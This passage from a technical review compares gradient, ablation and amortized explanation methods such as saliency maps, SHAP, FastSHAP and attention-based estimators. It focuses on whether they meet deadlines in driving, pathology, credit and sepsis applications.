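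The other two tests had similar results. In Breakout, maps often highlight a gap that the network has opened in the wall of bricks, as if it were aiming there. The gap became less prominent in the map when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left and more prominent when they shifted them to the right, so the highlight depended on where the gap was. In Amidar, they froze the score shown on the screen, reset it, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The network then played worse, to varying degrees, but the score stayed about as bright in the maps as before. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but a reader could not have predicted from them that the network would play worse. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to come up with hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

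## Cases with a deadline

A system works in real time if each result arrives before a deadline set by the task. The deadline can be a few milliseconds or several minutes, so whether an explanation method works in real time depends on the task. A map that takes 200 milliseconds is too slow for a car that plans ten times a second, but two minutes may be fast enough for a pathologist if the computer finishes the map before the pathologist opens the slide.

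### What real time demands

Perception and planning in self-driving cars typically run 10 to 20 times a second, according to *LSRE* (2025), a paper on detecting risky traffic situations. That leaves 50 to 100 milliseconds for each cycle. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that cars completed at least 91 per cent of their routes with up to 100 milliseconds of delay added to the driving network's response. With 200 milliseconds added, they completed at most 8 per cent, and collision rates reached 83 to 100 per cent.

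The limit also depends on the vehicle's speed and how it uses late results. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) set a deadline of 1.2 seconds for a full-size electric van. The van followed the newest plan but corrected its course every 10 milliseconds using its current position, so a late plan did less harm than a late steering command. At up to 4 metres per second, one model finished all three trips with an extra second of delay, but the safety driver had to take over on both trips with two extra seconds.

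An average can hide results that miss the deadline. *DriveMind* (2025) reports an average of 38.81 milliseconds per step for a simulated car, or about 25 steps a second, but about once every 100 steps the system calls a large model that takes 2,975 milliseconds. If the car waited for that call, it would miss about 75 steps in a row. Huang and colleagues therefore compare the deadline with the 95th percentile of latency, the time within which 95 per cent of results arrive. Even this allows one result in 20 to be late, which is one frame every second for a camera with 20 frames a second.

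The delay must be measured from when the camera takes the picture to when the result is ready to use. In the van, one model needed 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but the plan was ready 1.50 seconds after its newest camera frame. Converting and moving the images took most of the extra 0.47 seconds. Timing only the network passes for a saliency map would leave out similar steps, including drawing the map on a screen.

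Computing an explanation also uses processing power that the main model needs. Huang and colleagues timed five driving models in the parked van, first alone, then with the software needed for driving, and then with three display tools and the network program for an extra camera running as well. The table gives the median time per plan in milliseconds.

| Model | Alone | With driving software | With display tools as well |
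|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 947 | 976 | 1,133 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 509 | 598 | 980 |
| ReCogDrive | 627 | 741 | 1,334 |
| WAM-Flow | 900 | 1,207 | 2,657 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1,337 | 2,014 | 4,531 |

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown in the last column to the display tools, which pushed ReCogDrive past the 1.2-second deadline. Software that computes and draws saliency maps would need some of the same processor time, though the experiment did not involve such maps.

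Gradients can also be too slow if they run in the same loop as the main model. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) used a simulated car that has to respect six rules, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit. They calculated the gradient of each rule's cost with respect to the planned path to show how strongly the rule influenced it. Like an input saliency map, this requires backward passes. It raised the time per planning step from 251 to 465 milliseconds. On stored data the calculation took 63 milliseconds, less than a third of what it added in the live loop, so timing an explanation by itself can greatly understate how much it slows the system.

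### Before, during and after a decision

How long an explanation may take depends mainly on who uses it and when. If a car must produce an explanation before it acts, the time this takes adds to its reaction time. A person can't read an importance map in 50 milliseconds, so only another program could use it, for example to reject a plan when the map assigns no importance to a pedestrian. That program would also act on any errors in the map.

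A person who consults a model while working can wait only a little longer. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision support, says a two-second latency is too long for refreshing a dashboard. It also warns that explanations are of little use to doctors if they highlight different features for nearly identical patients. A fast method whose maps vary a lot between similar inputs could therefore meet the time limit and still be of little use.

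Ablation's long latency matters least in later review, such as a crash investigation, where there is time to spend minutes on each explanation. The investigator still needs enough throughput to cover the stored data, and the system must have saved the inputs and the exact version of the network.

### A simulated car

Xing and colleagues compared gradient saliency with ablation in a driving simulator that can run in real time. A small network with three convolutional layers had to steer a car along a motorway and avoid other vehicles. It received a 128 × 128 colour image every 0.05 seconds. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, a map made by blurring one part of the image at a time took 0.97 seconds. A plain gradient map took 0.0021 seconds, about 4 per cent of the time between frames.

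About 19 frames therefore arrived in the 0.97 seconds the computer took to make one ablation map. A car at 25 metres per second travels 24 metres in that time. If the computer starts on the newest frame as soon as it finishes a map, each map stays on the screen until the next one is ready, so the viewer always sees an explanation of a scene between one and two seconds old. In Xing and colleagues' examples, the delayed maps highlighted where the other vehicles had been, and the frames in between had no map.

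The gradient maps were ready in time but hard to use. They looked much the same for every scene, with high scores in the centre of the image, while blur ablation highlighted nearby vehicles and the kerb. Xing and colleagues based this comparison on example images and had no ground truth for the driving task, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for their timings.

The 0.97 seconds for ablation depends on the spacing between blurred positions and on whether the altered images were processed in batches. Xing and colleagues report neither. If they used every fifth pixel, as Greydanus and colleagues did, the image had 26 × 26 = 676 positions, and each run took about 1.4 milliseconds. This is plausible for such a small network running on one image at a time. The table shows the effect of other choices under that assumption. The last column shows the effect of batching if it made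 each run ten times faster.

| Positions | Runs | One at a time (s) | In batches (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 × 26 | 677 | 0.97 | 0.097 |
| 13 × 13 | 170 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| 5 × 5 | 26 | 0.037 | 0.004 |

With batches, a 13 × 13 map would take half the time between frames. The speed-up is realistic for a network this small. Preparing the images wouldn't take long, since one blurred copy of the frame can be used at every position and the masks never change. Without batches, only a map of about 5 × 5 positions would be ready before the next frame. Its blurred patches would have to be about 26 pixels wide to cover the image, which is probably too coarse to separate two distant cars.

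Current driving models are much larger, which makes the problem harder still. Huang and colleagues timed TransFuser, one of the faster models in their comparison, at 69 milliseconds per plan on an otherwise idle RTX A6000. The fastest large model built on a language or video model took 485 milliseconds. Even the coarsest ablation map in the table, which needs 26 runs, would take about 1.8 seconds on TransFuser and 12.6 seconds on the large model. If a gradient map takes as long as three forward passes, it would take about 0.2 seconds on TransFuser and 1.5 seconds on the large model. Neither method would then keep up with a camera that takes 20 frames a second, unless the explanation used a smaller network or only part of the large one. Batching would also save less time, because large models leave less of the processor idle.

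Ablation on the small network is fast enough for later review. Mapping all 200 frames from the last ten seconds before a crash takes just over three minutes. An hour of driving contains 72,000 frames, which would take more than 19 hours with ablation and two and a half minutes with gradients. A car could therefore show gradient maps during the drive, if they are informative, and save its frames so that engineers can later run ablation on the few seconds they care about.

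### Prostate slides

*Beyond Occlusion*, a pathology study by Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), found that the faster methods also scored better. The study's network detects prostate cancer in digital images of tissue samples, and the researchers used occlusion to show pathologists which tissue had led to each result. A slide measures about 105,000 × 222,000 pixels, so the network processes it as overlapping tiles of 512 × 512 pixels at reduced magnification. Occlusion runs the network many times for each tile and took 30 to 90 minutes per slide.

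Krebs and colleagues looked for a replacement among four faster methods: HiResCAM, CAM, GradCAM++ and Composite-LRP. CAM, the original class activation map, takes its weights from the network's final layer, and GradCAM++ is a modified Grad-CAM. Composite-LRP passes the output score backwards through the network according to a set of rules. They timed all the methods on one slide with 1,499 tiles.

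| Method | Time per tile (s) | Time per slide (min) | GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.04 | 0.99 | 1,084 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.08 | 2.19 | 1,578 |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 | 2.20 | 1,578 |
| Composite-LRP | 0.11 | 2.98 | 2,476 |
| Occlusion | 1.06 | 26.87 | 36,308 |

HiResCAM was 12 times as fast as occlusion and used one twenty-third of the memory. Occlusion took up three quarters of the memory on a 48-gigabyte card, so a second occlusion process would not fit. It probably used so much memory because it processed many covered copies of a tile at once.

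Three tests compared the quality of the maps.

- For faithfulness, Krebs and colleagues used ROAD, removing the highest-scoring 10 to 50 per cent of the pixels. CAM, GradCAM++ and HiResCAM all did significantly better than occlusion, which in turn beat Composite-LRP.
- For localization, they measured how much of a map's total score fell inside the area that pathologists had outlined as cancer. GradCAM++ and HiResCAM clearly did best.
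- For agreement, they measured how closely each map matched the one from occlusion. HiResCAM scored consistently high, and GradCAM++ did much better than CAM.

The first result is the strongest evidence that the faster maps are more faithful, although ROAD may favour smooth maps over the finely detailed ones of Composite-LRP. The localization test measures whether a map matches a pathologist's outline of the cancer, but the network could have used something outside that outline. A method scores well on the agreement test if its maps resemble occlusion maps, so the test can show that the new maps would look familiar to pathologists, but not that they are better. Krebs and colleagues justify the test by citing an earlier study, which found that occlusion maps of this network highlighted patterns that pathologists use.

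The network's design may also have suited the faster methods. After the last convolutional layer, the network keeps only the largest value in each grid and feeds these values to a single final layer, so the grids lie very close to the output. Under certain conditions, HiResCAM provably highlights every part of an image that raises the class score, but Krebs and colleagues note that this kind of pooling breaks those conditions. Only the largest value in a grid receives a gradient. If two areas of a tile contain the same cancerous pattern, HiResCAM can therefore attribute that feature's whole contribution to the area with the slightly stronger response. Occlusion can miss both areas, as in the earlier example of a car's two wheels.

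One pathologist, a co-author of the earlier study, then reviewed the CAM and HiResCAM maps for all 87 slides without seeing the occlusion maps. He found that both methods detected the known cancer patterns and that CAM also detected patterns of healthy tissue. HiResCAM was more sensitive to two of the cancer patterns, single chains of nuclei and large nuclei surrounded by a halo, but this produced "much more false positive labels". Krebs and colleagues nevertheless chose HiResCAM as the best method overall. They do not report how many false positives there were or how long a pathologist would take to check them. Because only one pathologist reviewed the maps, the study also can't show whether others would agree with him.

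With the group's own version of HiResCAM, the time for all 87 slides fell from 3.3 days to 2 hours, a factor of about 40. At the speeds in the table, the slides would have taken about 39 hours with occlusion and 3.2 hours with HiResCAM, a factor of about 12. The rest of the gain must come from the new software and from differences between the slides, so 12 is the better estimate of the speedup from changing the method.

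Krebs and colleagues call their goal "near real-time" explanation, but so far it has helped mainly in development. Their pathologist reviews the maps, they change the model, and the next set is ready in hours instead of days. In a hospital, the benefit would depend on how early the computer could start. Over a 12-hour night, one graphics card could prepare about 13 slides at the old rate and over 500 at the new one. Occlusion could be good enough for a small laboratory that scans its slides the day before, but a pathologist who wanted the map for a newly scanned slide would have to wait half an hour or more.

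### Explanations in bulk

Banks, online services and chip designers may need explanations for millions of inputs with only a few features each. Katakam timed methods on a neural network that classified tables of 20 numbers. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) used a classifier to detect malicious circuits hidden in chip designs. It labels each logic gate as suspicious or harmless from five features, such as the gate's distance from the nearest output. The last column of the table multiplies their times by a million.

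| Task | Method | Time each (ms) | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular decisions | SHAP | 33 | 9.2 hours |
| Tabular decisions | LIME | 15 | 4.2 hours |
| Tabular decisions | Integrated gradients | 2 | 33 minutes |
| Tabular decisions | AGOP-IxG | 0.02–0.10 | 20–100 seconds |
| Logic gates | LIME | 24.4 | 6.8 hours |
| Logic gates | SHAP | 1.10 | 18 minutes |
| Logic gates | Finite difference | 0.16 | 2.7 minutes |

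SHAP was 30 times faster on the gates mainly because their classifier consists of decision trees. A special version of SHAP computes exact scores from the structure of the trees, whereas the version for neural networks has to approximate them.

Katakam argues that AGOP-IxG, his own gradient method, is fast enough to return a reason with every denied credit application, while SHAP becomes prohibitive at a million decisions a day. He proposes this use but reports no deployment. At 33 milliseconds per decision, SHAP would need about nine hours for a million decisions, so one graphics card could finish the day's work overnight, and two could do it in under five hours. If only refused applications need a reason and a fifth are refused, one card could finish in under two hours. An applicant waiting at a website wouldn't notice 33 milliseconds either, although a single request could take longer,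 because Katakam timed a whole test set and divided by its size. The stronger argument for a fast method is that it saves computing costs, provided its scores are at least as accurate.

The fast method in the hardware study is called gradient attribution, but it estimates the gradient without backpropagation. Whitten and colleagues add 0.01 to one feature at a time, run the classifier again and divide the change in its output by 0.01. With five features this takes six runs, including one on the original values. This is ablation with a small change, and it is fast only because there are few features.

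It is also a poor fit for decision trees. A tree divides the features into ranges and gives the same output throughout each range, so the true derivative is zero except at the boundaries, where it doesn't exist. The five features are whole numbers, such as counts of logic levels. Unless the software rescales them, a step of 0.01 should almost never cross a boundary, and most scores should be exactly zero. Whitten and colleagues conclude that the method matches SHAP's rankings at seven times the speed, but in their results the two methods have different top features.

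Whitten and colleagues suggest screening all the gates with the fast method and then running SHAP on those it flags. They did not test this, and judging by their figures, the first step seems unnecessary because the classifier has already labelled every gate. In the test set of 11,392 gates, it marked 104 as suspicious, of which 50 belonged to malicious circuits. Explaining those 104 with SHAP would take about a tenth of a second, compared with 1.9 seconds for running the fast method on every gate and 13 seconds for running SHAP on every gate. A fast first pass would help only if it found some of the 22 malicious gates that the classifier missed, and they offer no evidence that it does.

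Screening worked better in language models, where attribution patching shortlists the components that researchers then patch. No other method provides that information with so little computation. In a deployed system, a refused loan, a suspicious gate or a driver grabbing the wheel often identifies, with less computation, the case that deserves a slower and more careful explanation. Chip designers are also under little time pressure because they check a design before manufacture, when even the seven hours LIME takes for a million gates could fit into the schedule.

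### Systems in actual service

Few published reports describe gradient or ablation explanations in systems in everyday use, and fewer still give a deadline or the time taken. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that industrial driving systems often add a saliency method such as Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or LIME to their perception network, but it names no such system. It also warns that explanations can lag behind updates to the driving model and mislead people. This can happen even when a map is computed instantly, because the map may describe an outdated version of the network.

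The driving model in *AUGUstus* (2026) can explain its decisions in words, but its fast configuration omits the explanation to save time. Explaining in words is neither a gradient nor an ablation method, but it is subject to the same deadline. On a data-centre processor, the model needs 73.6 milliseconds for a plan and about 4.5 seconds for an explanation of 166 tokens, long enough to make 61 plans. In the fast configuration, it runs 12 times a second on a real vehicle.

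Hospitals provide better evidence of models in daily use, but their deadlines are much longer. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, develops over hours. Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University Hospital, updates its risk scores every hour and checks every five minutes which patients meet the criteria for sepsis, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. An explanation that took several seconds would hardly delay such a system.

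COMPOSER, another sepsis model, has run in two emergency departments in San Diego. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, designed it to identify the features that raise or lower a patient's risk score at each point of the stay. In their tests on emergency patients, it raised an alarm a median of 2.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied its use as an alert for nurses. With the alert, 9.5 per cent of patients with sepsis died, compared with an expected 11.4 per cent without it. The study evaluated the alert as a whole, comparing periods before and after its introduction, so it can't show whether explanations contributed.

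The system produced an average of 235 alerts a month, so even if each took a minute to explain, the computing would take only about four hours a month. The nurses' time is more limited, since they chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half of the alerts, and an explanation has to be short enough to read before they make the call.

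## Training in advance so that explanations come fast

A developer can run ablation during training and use the results to make later explanations fast. The developer can train the network itself so that its plain gradients resemble ablation maps, train a separate network to predict the maps, or fit a simple formula that estimates ablation effects from numbers the model already computes. Later explanations then take about as long as a plain gradient, or less, but any fault in the ablation maps can carry over to them.

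### Retraining the network

In the simulated car, ablation maps arrived about a second late and gradient maps looked much the same for every scene. Xing and colleagues designed DIGR (distillation with selective input gradient regularization) for this situation. It trains a new network whose gradients are small wherever ablation had little effect.

1. Train a network on the task in the usual way.
2. Save some of the situations it meets and compute a blur ablation map for each. Xing and colleagues used 1,000 situations for the grid world with the red agent, 10,000 for Breakout and 2,500 for driving.
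3. Divide each map by its largest score, so that scores run from 0 to 1, and mark every input that scores 0.1 or less.
4. Give a new network random weights and train it to choose the same actions as the old one.
5. During the same training, penalise the new network's gradients at the marked inputs.

The loss that the training minimises is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Pᵢ ≤ 0.1] · Gᵢ + α · KL(π_old ‖ π_new),

averaged over many situations. Pᵢ is the old network's ablation score for input i, and Gᵢ is the new network's gradient score, also divided by the largest in its map. The factor 1[Pᵢ ≤ 0.1] equals 1 at marked inputs and 0 elsewhere. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both networks give every action the same probability and grows as they diverge. The constant α sets the balance between the two aims.

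The new network played about as well as the old one. On the grid-world test, its gradient maps had an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.840 for the old network's gradients and 0.989 for the ablation maps used in training. The average total score on empty squares fell from 278 to 0.

This test suits DIGR unusually well, because blur ablation and the answer key both mark empty squares as unimportant, even if the network responds to them. If the old network did respond to an empty square, the ablation maps did not show this, and DIGR trained the new network not to respond to it.

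The maps therefore explain the new network, not the old one, and two networks can choose the same actions for different reasons. This does no harm if the new network replaces the old one in the car, but an engineer shouldn't use the new network's maps to investigate a crash that the old network caused.

Even for the new network, a small gradient doesn't prove that an input is unused. A network can satisfy the penalty either by ignoring the input or by saturating, as the example function f from the first section does for x₁. Running ablation on the new network would distinguish these cases, but Xing and colleagues compared its gradients with ablation maps of the old one. They also found that the new network resisted four kinds of adversarial attack better. This may be partly because such attacks usually follow gradients to find a harmful change, and small gradients hamper that search.

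The loss also never penalises a map for leaving something out. A map that marked only one important pixel would satisfy the gradient term completely. The new maps did put less of their score on the important objects than the ablation maps did, 72.5 against 86.1.

The 2,500 ablation maps for driving would take about 40 minutes to compute, at 0.97 seconds each. Live ablation would take just as long to explain 2,500 frames, or about two minutes of driving, so computing the maps in advance soon saves more time than it takes. Training the new network takes additional time.

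### Mask networks

A developer who can't change a network can train a second one to explain it. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, did this for image classifiers. Some earlier methods searched for the important region of each image separately, by adjusting a mask over a hundred or more rounds. Their mask network receives an image and a class, and produces the mask in one forward pass. The training rewards masks that meet four conditions:

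- the mask is smooth
- it covers a small area
- the classifier still recognises the class when only the masked region remains
- the classifier no longer recognises the class when that region is removed.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a separate mask network for each of three ImageNet classifiers, on 250,000 images each. The mask networks could process more than 100 images per second. For one classifier, GoogLeNet, they drew a box around each mask and counted an error if the box didn't overlap well enough with the labelled object. The error rate was 36.9 per cent, compared with 41.7 for plain gradients, 43.1 for masks optimised image by image and 46.3 for a box always placed in the centre. This test measures how well a map finds the object, which may not be what the classifier used.

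The training needed safeguards against shortcuts. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct class, the network learned to mask the main object regardless of the class. They therefore supplied a false class 30 per cent of the time and then rewarded only a small mask. They also switched the fill at random between a blurred copy of the image and a noisy colour, so the network couldn't adapt to one fill. These measures make it harder to produce masks that fool the classifier, but they can't rule out the rerouting that Zhang and McMillan found in optimised masks.

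After training, the mask network predicts from the image which region the classifier would probably need, without running the classifier. The masks would therefore stay the same if someone replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the mask network may have its own biases and recommend studying them.

### Learning to predict Shapley values

In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained an explainer to predict SHAP scores without using accurate scores as training targets, which would take far too long to compute for a whole training set. They fitted the explainer to masked versions of many images, whereas KernelSHAP fits a linear model to many masked versions of one image.

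1. Pick a training image, a class and a random set S of image patches.
2. Let the explainer predict a score φᵢ for every patch, and add up the scores of the patches in S.
3. Run the classifier with only S visible, and subtract its output when everything is hidden.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference between the two results.

With v(S) as the output when only S is visible, the loss is

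(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the patches in S. A single random set says little about any one patch, but the explainer sees many sets and many similar images. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough explainer, the minimum of this loss gives the exact Shapley values, provided the scores for each image add up to the total change in output.

v(S) comes from a surrogate, a copy of the classifier trained on partly hidden images to match the original's predictions for the full images. The classifier itself is therefore never run on images with holes, which it did not see in training. But the scores describe the surrogate, so they are accurate for the classifier only if the surrogate matches its predictions closely.

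Other estimators needed roughly 200 to 2,000 runs of the model to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP prediction on tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for the images, so Jethani and colleagues used exclusion and inclusion tests, which are similar to deletion and insertion. The table gives the results for Imagenette, using maps of 14 × 14 patches.

| Method | Exclusion (lower is better) | Inclusion (higher is better) | Training (min) | 1,000 explanations (min) |
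|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 146 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 73 | 586 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.68 | 0.77 | – | 1,090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.74 | – | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.73 | – | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.73 | – | 1.05 |

FastSHAP was faster than every gradient method in the table and did at least as well on both tests, although its lead over Grad-CAM on exclusion is within the margin of error. The tests may favour FastSHAP somewhat, because they measured accuracy with an evaluation model that Jethani and colleagues had trained on partly hidden images, much like the surrogate.

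### Training on noisy maps

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found a simpler way to avoid computing accurate scores. They run KernelSHAP briefly on each training image and train the explainer to predict the resulting rough scores by ordinary regression. Suppose the true score of a patch is a, the rough score is a + e, and the explainer predicts p. If the error e is random and averages zero, the expected squared loss is

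(p − a)² + Var(e).

The second term doesn't depend on p, so the best prediction is still a. More noise slows the training but doesn't change what the explainer ultimately learns. If the errors average b instead of zero, the best prediction becomes a + b, and more data won't remove the bias.

Covert and colleagues tested this on Imagenette with 196 patches per image. The explainer's predictions were much closer to the true scores than the rough scores used in training, even when each rough score came from only 512 runs of the model on masked images. KernelSHAP alone needed 10,000 to 40,000 runs per image to match the explainer's accuracy, at least ten times as many as the training scores. When the researchers trained the explainer on scores from an estimator with a known bias, it learned poorly, as expected from the theory.

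They also compared the approaches with equal computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 runs per image, while the explainer learned from scores computed with 2,257 runs per image and used the remaining computation for training. The explainer was more accurate for every dataset from 250 to 10,000 images. Training an explainer on rough maps for a few hundred images can therefore improve those maps, even when there are no new images to explain. FastSHAP was about equally accurate for the same computation. The improvement was smaller for LIME because the size of its scores varies more from image to image.

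The difference between noise and bias also applies to ablation maps. Errors from using too few random masks average out during training, but a misleading fill value affects the maps systematically, so the explainer learns its effects. The explainer's maps also look clean whether or not they are right, whereas visible speckle in a RISE map is a sign that it used too few masks.

### Estimating ablation effects from attention

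FastSHAP's explainer receives the input but not the model's internal computations. In a transformer, the attention weights carry some information about those computations, and the model produces them anyway. Averaging them over the whole model gives an unreliable map, partly because attention heads have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates this with a report on an American football game. As the model generated an answer about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended strongly to the distances 27, 21 and 25 in the report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words.

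AT2, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns how much weight to give each attention head. It scores a sentence in the prompt by multiplying the attention the sentence receives from each head by that head's coefficient, then adding the results. To find the coefficients, AT2 removes random parts of many training prompts and fits the predicted effects to the measured ones. The coefficients belong to the heads, so they work for any new text, whereas LIME's apply to only one input. The researchers report that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that run many ablations for every example, and several times more efficient. When they used its scores to remove unimportant parts of a text before asking questions about it, the model's answers improved.

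Kang and colleagues applied the same idea in a streaming estimator for models that reason about pictures, where computing a separate gradient or ablation for each of thousands of tokens takes a lot of compute.

1. Divide the picture into regions that follow the outlines of objects.
2. For each step of the model's reasoning, usually a sentence, average the attention that each head pays to each region. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers per region.
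3. For each training example, hide 32 random sets of regions and measure how much less probable the model's own words become.
4. Find one coefficient per head so that the predicted effects correlate as strongly as possible with the measured ones.
5. In use, multiply the attention numbers by the coefficients and add them up. This takes no extra run of the model.

The last step runs in the background, so the map for one sentence appears while the model is writing the next. The reported training time for 2,000 examples is about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. However, an appendix lists 2 to 4 hours for only 500 examples, so 2,000 may take closer to 8 to 16 hours.

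The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The correlation is between the predicted and measured effects of hiding regions. The drop is the fall in log-probability after hiding the five highest-scoring regions.

| Method | Correlation | Drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
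| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Streaming estimator | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

AttnLRP passes the output score backwards through the model using special rules, and TAM multiplies attention weights by the size of the signals they carry. The correlation of 0.31 for random scores is surprisingly high, probably because hiding more regions usually has a larger effect, which any set of positive scores would predict.

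Kang and colleagues count a method as real-time if it explains at least 10 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Input gradients take 2.80 seconds to explain 10 tokens, or 3.6 tokens per second, so they miss the threshold. The streaming estimator explains about 417 tokens per second.

At the speed given earlier, real ablation handles 6.7 tokens per second. That misses the threshold but just exceeds the reading speed of about 6 tokens per second that Kang and colleagues cite. The gradient method LibraGrad needs no training and handles 83 tokens per second. Averaged over four models, it had a correlation of 0.66 and a drop of 0.85, compared with 0.70 and 1.00 for the streaming estimator. The estimator's advantage over LibraGrad is therefore mainly in accuracy.

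The comparison somewhat favours the estimator because it was trained to maximise the same kind of correlation that the test measures. Real ablation, averaged over the same models, scored only slightly higher, with 0.72 and 1.02. Its correlation was well below 1 because it hides one region at a time, and the effects of several regions don't simply add up. The linear estimator explained 65 per cent of the variation in measured effects, and a small neural network with 256 times as many parameters explained only 67 per cent.

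### How many explanations repay the training

If training takes time T, and each explanation takes time c with the old method and c′ with the new one, the training has paid for itself after

n = T / (c − c′)

explanations. The table applies this to the times Jethani and colleagues measured for FastSHAP on Imagenette and on CIFAR-10, whose larger training set made training slower. For KernelSHAP with the surrogate, T is only the additional training that FastSHAP needs.

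| Alternative to FastSHAP | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 125 | 720 |
| KernelSHAP | 135 | 1,530 |
| SmoothGrad | 145,000 | 722,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 166,000 | 797,000 |
| Grad-CAM | 563,000 | 2,040,000 |

Training an explainer thus saves computation overall almost immediately when it replaces sampled ablation, but only after hundreds of thousands of images when it replaces gradients. A camera recording 20 frames per second would reach that point, 563,000 images, in about eight hours. A hospital that explains a hundred scans a day would need 15 years, and would surely have replaced the network by then.

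Faster software could raise the break-even point. KernelSHAP took 65 seconds per image on Imagenette, or about 27 milliseconds for each of the 2,440 runs that Covert and colleagues give as its default for 196 patches. If batching allowed 1,000 runs per second, as in the earlier example, each explanation would take 2.4 seconds and the break-even point would rise from 135 images to about 3,600.

Whether the streaming estimator is worth training depends on whether someone needs the maps while the model is writing. Assuming 4.5 hours of training and 2,000 tokens per answer, the estimator makes up its training time after about 29 answers compared with input gradients and 55 compared with ablation, if both run token by token. Compared with LibraGrad, it takes about 820 answers. Someone who can wait until the text is finished can ablate 50 regions in 51 forward passes. Training takes about 66,000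 passes, including one intact run per example, enough to ablate about 1,300 finished answers.

The developer has to train a new estimator whenever the model is updated. Kang and colleagues had to train one for every model, because the coefficients depend on what that model's heads do. If a company updates its model every week, each estimator must save more computation within that week than was used to train it.

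### Unfamiliar inputs

An explainer can fail on inputs unlike those in its training data, even if the model handles them well. For example, an explainer for the example function f might be trained only on inputs with x₁ between 0 and 1. In that range the removal effect of x₁ equals x₁, so the explainer could learn to return x₁. At x₁ = 2 it would then give a score of 2, although the true effect is 1.

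Kang and colleagues tested their estimator on tasks it had not been trained for. On questions about documents, the correlation was 0.70 after training on documents and 0.54 after training on mathematics. The drop from hiding the top five regions differed more, at 0.78 and 0.48 respectively. Training on a mixture of all five kinds of task avoided this decline. An estimator trained without medical images reached a correlation of 0.67 on radiology questions, slightly above AttnLRP's 0.66, probably because it uses the model's attention as input instead of the image.

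Wrong answers are a more serious problem. The training used only examples that the model had answered correctly. When the model was reasoning towards a wrong answer, the estimated ablation effects began to match the real ones less closely after about a fifth of the text. The maps are therefore least reliable when a user most needs to find out what went wrong.

Kang and colleagues suggest using this deterioration as an early warning, but measuring it requires the real ablations that the estimator was meant to replace. They also propose a warning based only on the estimates, which tended to shift from region to region in failed attempts. After 30 per cent of the text, this shifting predicted failure with an AUC of 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5, which is too weak to rely on by itself. In one of their analyses, maps for invented objects were slightly more concentrated than usual, but elsewhere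 they describe such maps as diffuse, so a reader can't recognise an invented object from the shape of its map.

In unfamiliar situations, DIGR may fail more visibly than a mask network or FastSHAP. Its maps are real gradients of the network in use, and the training suppressed those gradients only in situations like the ones it covered. In other situations the speckle may return, and a viewer could notice it, while a mask network or FastSHAP would still produce a smooth map.

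### Noticing errors

SHAP scores should add up to the difference between the output for the intact input and the output with everything hidden, which takes almost no computation to check. In the example with x₁ = 2, the explainer's scores add up to 1.97 but the output differs by only 0.97, so at least one score is wrong.

FastSHAP can remove this gap by spreading it evenly over all the scores. Jethani and colleagues prove that this brings the scores closer to the true values. In the example, the scores would change from 2 and −0.03 to 1.5 and −0.53. They are closer overall and add up correctly, but both are still wrong, and x₂ looks far more important than it is. A developer should therefore record the gap before correcting it. A small gap doesn't prove that the map is right, since an explainer that swapped the scores of two patches would still have the correct total.

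For other explainers, a developer can hide the region with the highest score and run the model again. If the output barely changes, the score was probably too high, unless another region provides the same information. This check takes one extra forward pass per explanation, but it can't find important regions that the explainer missed. Finding those requires ablating regions with low scores too, at least for a random sample of inputs. With 50 regions, ablating every region for one in every hundred finished answers adds about half a forward pass per answer on average. The sample should include wrong answers, and the developer can add the ablation results to the training data for the next version of the explainer.
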